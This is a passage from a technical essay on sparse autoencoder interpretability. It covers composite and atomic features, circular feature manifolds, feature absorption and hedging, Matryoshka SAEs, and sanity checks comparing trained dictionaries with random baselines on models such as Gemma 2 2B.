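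A model could have a separate concept of Einstein whose direction was merely close to those of related concepts. Let the Einstein direction be

$$e = 0.5\,s + 0.5\,g + 0.71\,u$$

where $s$ stands for scientist, $g$ for German and $u$ for whatever is unique to Einstein, all at right angles and of length 1. A meta-SAE that found $s$ and $g$ would explain half of the squared length (0.25 + 0.25) and would produce a sensible list of parts. The other half would be precisely what makes the direction Einstein's. An average of 55% explained is just what one might see if many features were like this, although it would also fit a mixture of true composites and features with no parts at all.

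Bricken and colleagues had already suggested why related concepts should have similar directions. Features that lead to similar predictions need similar effects on the neurons, so a model might give "Einstein" and "scientist" similar directions because similar words follow both. The multiple-choice test can't distinguish this explanation from composition. Its four wrong answers came from random features, so knowing that the right answer related to science would often be enough to pick it.

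The experiment therefore gives good evidence that an SAE's features are not independent, and weaker evidence that they are compounds. Examining the 45% of the variance that the meta-features did not explain would be more decisive. If it is mostly noise, the features are compounds, but if the model uses it to retrieve facts about Einstein, then Einstein is a concept of its own.

### Broad features that come back

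Recent work on much larger dictionaries has made composite features look less inevitable. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that activations are sums of atomic directions, with at most K active on any input. They prove that, under certain conditions, the atomic dictionary is the only efficient one. No other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active features per input, and a smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many.

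The nine combinations of colour and shape halve the number of active features only because each colour and shape always has strength 1. The theorem requires strengths to vary freely, so they are not a counterexample. For a pale blue square, with blue at 0.5 and square at 1, the closest a "blue square" feature can get is (0.75, 0.75), which leaves a squared error of 0.125, while separate features for blue and square reconstruct it exactly. To match that with one active feature per input, a dictionary of composites would need another feature for every shade.

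Peng and colleagues use the same assumption to make predictions about real SAEs. A dictionary that is too small for all the atoms should still find the most common ones, and larger dictionaries should keep these while adding rarer ones. If larger dictionaries only split existing features, broad features would disappear as dictionaries grew.

The team trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 72.6% of the directions for Google's model and 69.4% for Nvidia's had a close match in every larger dictionary. A direction could persist while its feature fired on fewer inputs as the dictionaries grew, so the team also compared when features fired. By that measure, 60% and 66% persisted, respectively. These results are evidence against the view that larger dictionaries simply replace broad features with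 narrow ones, although a substantial minority of features did change.

The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost to splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. Peng and colleagues found cases of this in features for spelling. They looked for the feature that best picked out inputs with the prefix "a" and measured its sensitivity to longer prefixes:

| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
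|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

They explain the dip by the number of features an SAE has available for a family of concepts. Suppose the model has atomic features for pets, dogs and cats. An SAE with one available feature learns a blend that fires on every pet. With two, it does best by learning "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no feature fires on pets in general. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. On this account, splitting produces composites only at intermediate dictionary sizes.

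However, sparsity may matter more than dictionary size. In this experiment, the smaller dictionaries allowed 32 active features and the largest allowed 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features, and predict that Anthropic's large SAEs have this problem. Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Peng and colleagues would interpret these as composites that share a San Francisco component.

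The largest SAE that Peng and colleagues trained for Google's model also has over 100,000 pairs of parent and child features, such as "potatoes" and "hash browns". Dorrell's theory rules out such pairs, but it applies to SAEs trained under a different rule. Dorrell studied SAEs with a penalty on all feature activity, so merging features always improves the training objective. Peng and colleagues used SAEs with a fixed cap on the number of active features and no penalty below it, so merging brings no improvement if the cap is high enough.

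The case for atomic features is still incomplete. The evidence comes from embedding models, but most interpretability researchers want to understand chat models. The recovery theorem covers only dictionaries with fewer features than there are atoms, so it doesn't show what an unlimited dictionary would contain. When Peng and colleagues broke features down into atoms, they used the features of their largest SAE as stand-ins for the atoms, which assumes that those features don't have parts.

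### Features that are not single directions

All of these accounts assume that a feature is a single direction with a strength. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports features that need at least two directions. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and do the same for the months of the year. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations such as finding the day that falls a given number of days after another.

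Seven days equally spaced around a circle are about 51 degrees apart, so moving forward four days means turning by about 206 degrees. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday and Sunday both have a first coordinate of 0.62. Neither coordinate has a sensible meaning by itself, because the angle identifies the day, and finding the angle takes both coordinates. Engels and colleagues call such features irreducible because they do not break down into independent or separately occurring parts.

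An SAE can only cover a circle with straight directions, and no particular number of them is the right one. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added features, up to several dozen, with each feature firing on a shorter arc. The loss falls for the same reason as in the blue square example. A point halfway between two directions at right angles needs a total strength of 1.41, but a feature aimed straight at it needs only 1. On a circle of weekdays, the features could have clear labels, such as "Tuesday" in a small dictionary and "Tuesday evening" in a larger one. Every feature would be monosemantic, and a larger dictionary would always seem to have found finer concepts.

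This could crowd out rarer features, because every piece of a circle uses up a place in the dictionary. In Michaud and colleagues' model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a curved feature with n pieces is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. If β is smaller than α, cutting common curves into more pieces continues to pay better than finding rare features, and the number of distinct features in a dictionary of size N grows only as

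$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary a hundred times larger finds only about 25 times as many features. In one simulation, a single very common curved feature took up most of a dictionary with 100 million entries, and the dictionary found only 3 million features in all.

It is unclear whether real SAEs behave this way. Firing rates in published SAEs for Google's Gemma suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7, but other methods give lower values. In the toy experiments, β was about 0.05 for some high-dimensional spheres. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, which is probably more realistic, the SAEs stopped improving after about two features per dimension, or four for a circle. This may be because the encoder turns a feature on when its input passes a threshold, which picks out a fixed arc only if all the points are equally far from the centre.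 Michaud and colleagues also found few live features with near-duplicate directions in the Gemma SAEs, where extreme tiling would have produced many.

A follow-up by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked at curves in Llama 3.1 8B, including those for weekdays, years and colours. They describe three ways that an SAE can represent a curve:

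- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of features spans the whole curve, and the same group is active at every point.
- **Shattering:** almost separate sets of features cover different stretches of the curve.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping and partly redundant features cover it, and no compact group accounts for the whole.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE. On average, these diluted the curves along which the model arranges values such as calendar years, with individual features usually responding to one region of a curve. Most SAEs had some features that fired on years with a particular final digit and others that tracked the decade. Someone who found the feature for years ending in 7 could describe it precisely and still not know that the model arranges years along a curve. The researchers conclude that only the whole group of features has geometric meaning. They could recover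 some groups by checking which features tend to fire together and which tend not to, but similarity between decoder directions was a poor guide. They consider this method a workaround, because features that respond to a mixture of things blur the groups.

Splitting a curve into separate features may describe it clumsily but not falsely. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, places line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the line. In a dictionary of 10 million features, ten fired on overlapping ranges of this count. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. When the researchers replaced the activation within those six dimensions with the average for a different count,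 the model changed where it broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues treat the ten features and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing. They discovered the mechanism through the features, but the curve made some steps much simpler to explain, such as how the model compares the current count with the line width. They call the extra work of reasoning about many small pieces a "complexity tax". The ten features also had counterparts in dictionaries of other sizes, although some of them split by line width.

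A different kind of dictionary might avoid this overhead. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used blocks of directions instead of single directions as the units for image models. The blocks described activations in fewer bits than ordinary dictionary features did, so they were better units for those models by the description-length criterion. The concepts found this way typically had two to four dimensions.

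### What would decide between the accounts

Dictionary size and sparsity usually change together, so an informative test is to hold the size fixed and allow more features to be active at once. The narrow features should survive if the model itself uses them, but should be replaced by their component features if the SAE combined those components to keep fewer features active. The result for the prefix "a" came from this kind of test and supports the composite explanation, but it concerns spelling in an embedding model. The same test on base64 features in a language model would be directly relevant to the 2023 conjecture.

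Interventions could show whether the model processes a feature as a compound. A researcher could subtract the blue component from "blue square", add red, and check whether the model behaves as it does when given a red square. For "Einstein", the researcher could remove the shared components and, separately, the remainder, to see which the model needs to answer questions about relativity. Deeper models would be better for this than Anthropic's one-layer model, because later layers can respond to a combination in ways that the sum of its parts would not predict.

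Researchers can test a suspected curve by comparing the effect of moving an activation along it with the effect of turning up a single feature. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations from one weekday's average towards another's, and the model's predictions changed smoothly. They argue that changing only one feature tends to push the activation off the curve. A dictionary of single directions could still describe the curve accurately, but a researcher who wanted to change the model's behavior would have to adjust the features for that curve together.

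The answer may well differ from concept to concept. "Base64 that encodes ASCII" could be a real distinction in the model even if "blue square" is a by-product of the sparsity penalty and "Tuesday" is part of a circular representation of the days of the week. All three features would get short, accurate explanations and high specificity scores, so a researcher who checks only for a single meaning would have no reason to treat them differently.

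## Can a feature with one meaning miss cases it should cover?

People usually interpret a dictionary feature by reading text on which it fires. These examples can reveal a second meaning, but they leave out the cases the feature misses. SAE training encourages one pattern of misses, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. In feature absorption, a general feature stops firing on some of its cases because a more specific feature carries the general meaning there.

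### How sparsity makes holes in a feature

Chanin and colleagues demonstrated absorption with made-up concepts whose directions had length 1 and were at right angles. One concept, the parent, was present on 25% of inputs. Another, the child, was present on 5%, and only when the parent was. For example, "starts with S" would be a parent and the word "short" its child.

If an SAE gives each concept its own feature, the feature strengths add up to 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 on average. But the SAE can also point the child's feature halfway between the parent direction $p$ and the child direction $c$. Like the "blue square" feature, the child's feature then rebuilds an input containing both concepts by itself, at a strength of about 1.41, so the parent's feature doesn't have to fire.

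| Concepts present | Share of inputs | Separate features (parent, child) | Absorption (parent, child) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Neither | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average total strength | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every input perfectly, but absorption has the lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The encoder can easily keep the parent latent from firing when the child is present. If the parent's encoder row is $p - c$, its dot product with the input is 1 when the parent is alone and 0 when the child is there too. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs that learned this pattern. When they made the child independent of the parent, the SAE recovered every concept correctly.

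Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the penalty. Their formula gives a cost of 0.25 instead of 0.27 because it lets the child's direction be longer than 1, which SAE training normally forbids. The conclusion survives the correction. If the child's feature takes over a share δ of the parent's direction, the cost with directions of length 1 is

$$0.20 + 0.05\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}\right)$$

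which falls steadily as δ goes from 0 to 1. Absorption also pays in SAEs that cap the number of active features instead of charging for their strength, because it uses one feature where two would otherwise be active. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, prove that both kinds of training favour it.

The parent's feature in this example has a specificity of 100%, because the parent concept is present whenever the feature fires. Its sensitivity is 80%, because the concept is present on 25% of inputs and the feature fires on 20%. Reading every input on which the feature fires would not reveal the cases it misses.

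Less tidy conditions produce partial absorption. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the parent's feature fired alongside the child's at only 0.22 when the parent's true strength was 1, and not at all when it was 0.75. Absorption also doesn't require the child to always occur with the parent. In another experiment, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, and the parent's feature still dropped to 0.67 when both were present.

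### A feature for "starts with S"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. They chose a spelling task because anyone can check the right answer for every token. The prompt listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to give. For each letter, they also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a property along one direction of the activations. The probe locates the letter information without relying on the SAE.

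In an SAE with about 16,000 features, feature 6510 seems to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, an average of specificity and sensitivity that is low if either is low, is 0.81. But it doesn't fire on the token "short", although the probe detects the S and the model can name the letter. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly as feature 6510 usually does, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

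The researchers then checked whether the model uses this contribution. They ablated each feature on "short" and measured how much the model's score for S fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Ablating feature 1085 had a far larger effect than ablating any other. When they removed the probe's direction from feature 1085 and repeated the ablation, the effect was no longer significant. The model therefore gets the letter from a small component of a feature that most people would label "short".

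This weakens an argument for putting specificity first. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature missed some Arabic, but the other features that covered the gaps were recognisably about Arabic. Feature 1085 covers the gap left by feature 6510, but its obvious description doesn't mention first letters, so someone tracing why the model answered "S" could easily conclude that the model had memorised the spelling of one word.

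Ordinary feature splitting is less troublesome. In another Gemma Scope SAE, one feature fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Neither covers the whole letter, but both follow a simple rule and are easy to find, whereas no rule about letters would explain why a feature for words that start with S excludes "short". Chanin and colleagues point out that the two L features may be more useful than a single feature, depending on the task.

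### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues measure absorption separately for each letter:

1. They find the main features for the letter by training a classifier on one dictionary feature, then two, and so on. A further feature counts as part of a split if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. They collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main features are silent.
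3. On each of these tokens, they estimate the effect of ablating every active feature. They count the token as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 greater than the runner-up.
4. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

They chose these thresholds by inspecting cases, and report that nearby values would work about as well. The rate is probably an underestimate because it leaves out partial absorption, where the main feature fires weakly, and cases where several specific features share the parent's direction. The method also can't detect absorption after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write its answer, so ablating features at the original word has little effect.

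Using the metric, the researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some that they trained on two other small models. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with a lower L0, and it varied widely between letters. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 0.49 for an SAE with 65,536 features and an L0 of 40, which means the main features did not activate on about half of the tokens that the probe classified correctly.

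Allowing more active features reduces absorption but can make each feature less specific. In Gemma Scope, letter features tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity in SAEs with a low L0 (few active features per token), and lower specificity but higher sensitivity in SAEs with a high L0. A researcher who chose an SAE by specificity alone would therefore tend to pick one whose features miss many cases.

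Most of this evidence concerns spelling, which may not be typical of what language models represent. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts. It also replaces the ablation with a simpler requirement, that one feature supply at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe direction. Chanin and colleagues had suggested such a change because it works at every layer, but without the ablation, the test no longer shows that the model uses the absorbed information.

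### Testing features on new text

Measuring absorption requires a known concept and labelled examples of it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a test that needs neither. They collected 15 short passages on which a feature fired and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity score is the share of the new passages on which it fires. They didn't give GPT-4.1-mini a written description of the feature, so a vague or mistaken description can't lower the score.

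They applied this test to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. Most of the features they tested did well, but some apparently clear features did not. Of 1,347 features with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.24.

A low score could also mean that the new passages were poor imitations of the feature's original examples. To check this, human raters compared passages with those examples without knowing where the passages came from. Of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the feature, they rated 79% as indistinguishable from the examples and only one as unrelated. They rated a similar share, 83%, of the real passages that did activate the feature as indistinguishable.

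Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. It ranged from 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and from 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million, so the share of missed passages roughly doubled. The pattern remained when Tian and colleagues controlled for how often features fired. SAEs with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity, as in the spelling task.

These averages come from a selected group of features. The researchers left out any feature that had too few examples or that often stopped firing when they shortened its examples. This removed 51% of features in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest. The remaining features are more common and probably simpler than most, so the averages are weak evidence about rare features or those that depend on a long context.

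The test can also miss absorption. Suppose "short" makes up 1% of the words that GPT-4.1-mini writes when it imitates the examples for "starts with S". The chance that it appears at least once in ten passages is about 10%, so a feature whose only gap is "short" will usually get a perfect score. A feature can also score badly for reasons other than absorption. Tian and colleagues show that clear features can have large gaps, but they don't show how many of those gaps occur because a more specific feature activates instead.

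### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues train one large dictionary but require its first features to rebuild the activations without help from the later ones. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, the main part of the loss is

$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

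where $m$ takes several values up to the full dictionary size. Their main experiments used 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

This penalizes a hole in a general feature. Suppose the parent's feature is in the smallest dictionary and the child's is only in the full one. On an input with both concepts, the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 1 if the parent's feature fires and 2 if it doesn't. The child's feature can fill the hole in the full dictionary, but it can't reduce the smallest dictionary's error.

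Bussmann and colleagues illustrate the effect in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not activate on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own features. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features also had separate features for both names, but it kept a general feature that still activated on them.

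On Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, the gains and costs relative to a BatchTopK SAE were as follows:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Automated interpretability scores were about the same for both, but training a Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer. For someone who needs reliable general features, the large reduction in absorption easily justifies the extra training time.

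Bussmann and colleagues also reported large gains on two tests of how well SAE features isolate a concept, but those results are less convincing. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that at some settings the scores on both tests get worse as an SAE trains, and recommended against using either. Chanin did not assess the absorption metric. Artificial data provides better support. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a dataset from 16,384 known features, many of them arranged in hierarchies, and compared five types of SAE. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the data poorly but recovered the features best, though imperfectly.

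### Feature hedging

The smaller dictionaries inside a Matryoshka SAE are prone to a problem called feature hedging. When an SAE has too few features to represent two correlated concepts separately, it mixes part of the missing concept into the feature for the other one (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Feature Hedging*).

The parent and child from the absorption example also show how hedging works. Suppose the SAE has room for only one feature. If that feature points exactly along the parent's direction, the SAE never reconstructs the child, and its average squared error is 0.05. If the feature tilts towards the child, with about a quarter as much of the child's direction as of the parent's, the error falls to 0.038. The tilt adds a small error when the parent is alone but reduces the error when both are present. The SAEs that the researchers trained in this setting did mix in about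 a quarter of the child's direction. A higher sparsity penalty did not prevent this, because the tilt doesn't make the feature fire more often.

In this case the feature fires on exactly the inputs that contain the parent, so its specificity and sensitivity are both 100%, but it also adds some of the child's direction every time it fires. A hedged feature for "starts with S" could fire on every S word and still push the model slightly towards "short". Even a thorough check of when the feature fires would not reveal this.

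Absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries, while hedging gets worse in smaller ones. To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training. If the existing features had been hedging, they should lose components that the new features now represent. The researchers measured how far the existing features' directions moved along the new ones, beyond what is expected by chance. Hedging was much stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

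A Matryoshka SAE reduces some absorption but introduces hedging, because its smallest dictionaries have to cover everything with few features. Absorption subtracts some of the child from the parent's encoder row, while hedging adds some. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso used this opposition to design a balanced version, which gives the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy example with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 nearly cancelled both problems. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several scores over a standard Matryoshka SAE and kept absorption low. But the researchers showed that a single weight can't always balance every group of concepts, so balancing reduces both problems without eliminating them.

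### Other remedies

Jin and colleagues tried to reduce absorption without nested dictionaries. Their method penalizes features that have similar directions, and the penalty grows with how strongly those features fire across a batch of inputs. In the parent-and-child example, separate features are at right angles, so the penalty is zero. Absorption raises their cosine similarity to 0.71, so the penalty applies.

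In SAEs with 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B, Jin and colleagues' penalty lowered absorption below that of BatchTopK SAEs and of an earlier method that pushes directions apart, without harming reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption but reconstructed the activations less well. Jin and colleagues prove that their penalty discourages absorption under a condition that held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked. They also warn that the penalty may suppress distinct concepts whose directions are moderately similar. This is a real risk if Bricken and colleagues are right that models give related concepts similar directions.

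Absorption also persists in image models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports that nested dictionaries reduced absorption but mostly learned abstract features without a clear hierarchy. In an SAE built with an explicit hierarchy, parent and child features fired together consistently, but their activation strengths were poorly correlated, which the paper calls soft absorption.

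A low absorption rate on first letters does not guarantee good sensitivity in general. Tian and colleagues tested seven types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, and sensitivity declined with dictionary size in all of them. The nested training of Matryoshka SAEs may prevent only the kind of gap it was designed to prevent.

### Is "S except short" good enough?

A defender of monosemanticity can accept that features have gaps and write better descriptions. "Starts with S, except for the word *short*" is accurate and easy to understand, and a person could use it to predict when the feature fires. If the description of feature 1085 is also corrected, to something such as "the word *short*, including its first letter", the two descriptions together explain what happens on that token.

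This answer works well when there are few exceptions. At an absorption rate of 0.49, however, the exceptions make up about half of the tokens that the probe classifies correctly. An accurate description would have to list many words, so it would explain little.

The exceptions may also depend on the dictionary rather than the model. "Lily" was an exception in the SAE with 1,000 features but not in the one with 300, although both described the same model. "Female words except *Lily*" correctly describes when the larger SAE's feature fires, but anyone who took it to describe the model would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name.

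The exceptions can also be hard to find by searching for features whose directions resemble the general feature's, because the resemblance can be very weak. Chanin and colleagues report that most absorbing features have a cosine similarity with the probe of about 0.05 to 0.15. Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have about 2,300 dimensions, and among 16,000 random directions in that space, more than 100 would have a similarity above 0.05. The similarity of 0.12 for "short" would stand out, but many weaker cases would not.

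Finding exceptions by checking labelled examples is practical for spelling but much harder for deception or harmful requests. Finding them would also matter more there, because absorption affects cases distinctive enough to have their own features. A general deception feature affected by absorption could fail to activate on some of the most recognisable kinds of deception. A researcher with enough labelled examples to find these gaps could monitor the specific features as well as the general one, but could also use the examples to train a linear probe. In the spelling task, no SAE feature identified first letters as well as the probes did.

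## Would the test reject a dictionary that had not found the model's own features?

The spelling features of Gemma 2 2B had gaps, but they captured something the model uses. A dictionary could look monosemantic without matching anything the model has learned. Researchers can check for this by scoring units that should score badly, such as random directions or the features of an untrained network. If these score as well as ordinary dictionary features, a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

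### Random directions in image networks

This kind of check is older than SAEs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013) studied a classifier of handwritten digits and AlexNet, a classifier of photographs. They compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons with those that most strongly activated random directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. The top images for a given neuron or random direction seemed to share a property, such as a round stroke in the upper part of a digit. They concluded that neurons were no better than random directions for finding meaning.

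A likely reason is that these networks place similar images close together in activation space. The images farthest along any direction then tend to be neighbours, so they look alike even if the network makes no special use of that direction.

Stricter scoring gave a different result. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) used a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. It compared the regions where each neuron's activity was in the top 0.5% with the regions labelled for each concept. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of their combined area, which is a low threshold.

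They then applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of one AlexNet layer, making each new unit a mixture of the old ones. This loses no information. When they retrained the later layers of a similar network, it reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it. But the rotation reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%. Some rotated units, including one for heads, still had very consistent top images and did worse only on the whole dataset. Szegedy and colleagues had judged directions by top images alone, the kind of evidence least able to distinguish a neuron from a random mixture.

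### Dictionaries for untrained transformers

Another control for SAEs is to apply the same method to a model stripped of what it has learned. Bricken and colleagues did this by training an SAE on the shuffled copy of their one-layer transformer. The SAE produced mostly single-token features, which fire on one particular word or piece of a word. Automated interpretability scores also distinguished the trained transformer from the shuffled one.

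That separation shrinks in larger models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise matching the mean and variance of its original matrix. A second version did the same but kept the trained embeddings, and a third was the model before training. They also included a control that should fail completely, in which a token got a new random embedding every time it appeared.

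For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 features. It then used each explanation to judge whether the feature fired on marked tokens in a set of passages. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, which fits the earlier result from a one-layer transformer.

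A random transformer can produce clear features because its input is already sparse. Only one token out of tens of thousands occupies each position, and in every version except the control, that token always enters as the same vector. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and $z$ is a list of strengths, mostly zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

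$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which has new directions but the same sparse strengths. An SAE may therefore still be able to find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they left open which effect matters more.

A feature that fires only on the token "span" does have one meaning, and a randomised transformer's activations do contain the token's identity, so the scores are correct in that sense. But a high average score can't establish that an SAE has found anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues separated trained from randomised models better by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, while features in randomised models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth.

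Language may also be an unusually easy case for random networks. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, isn't a single token and need not be rare.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

Untrained models show what happens when there is little to find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also tested the opposite case, using artificial activations made from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. To help the SAEs, they matched the settings to the data, with exactly 3,200 dictionary features and a target L0 of 20.

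In the easier version, every planted feature was equally common. In the harder one, the most common feature appeared about 20,000 times as often as the rarest, which is closer to what researchers see in language models.

| SAE type | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

In the harder version, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, so reconstruction quality did not indicate which had found more of the planted directions. In the easier version, BatchTopK explained about 67%, but only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of its features. TopK succeeded in the easier version, so the necessary information was available and the other three types failed because of how they were trained.

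The 7–9% of features that the SAEs recovered were almost exclusively the most common ones. Under the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE could therefore describe most of what happens in the data while missing most of the features. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the rare features matter.

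The artificial data also has more active features per dimension than a real model. It has one for every 5 dimensions, while the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B typically had one for every 14. Its features are also independent of each other. When the team used SynthSAEBench, where features are correlated, TopK again recovered them best and Matryoshka did worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka SAEs the best at recovery on the same benchmark, so the ranking probably depends on details of training. The finding that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery is more secure.

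### Partly random dictionaries

Nobody has a list of true features for a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with three baselines in which they restricted part of the dictionary to random values:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder's directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder trains as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
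- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's rows stay random. The thresholds for firing and the decoder still train.

Each dictionary had 73,728 features. Besides reconstruction and interpretability, the team measured probing and editing. The probing test measures how accurately the single best feature detects a concept, such as a profession or a programming language. In the editing test, a trained selector chooses which feature strengths to copy from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

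The headline comparison is 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, with the baseline first each time. These figures come from whichever baseline did best on each measure. The results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features show that no single baseline matched the ordinary SAE on everything:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
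|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

"Match" also slightly overstates the result. Over three runs of each SAE, on two models and several layers, ordinary SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Still, the margins are uncomfortably small for scores that people use as evidence of real features. Guessing would score 0.5 on the probing test, so the frozen decoder kept most of the ordinary SAE's advantage over chance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will align with any given concept by luck.

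### How random are the baselines?

The soft-frozen decoder, which produced the high interpretability score, is less random than it sounds. Let $w$ be a feature's random starting direction and $t$ the direction of something the model really represents. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so the SAE could learn

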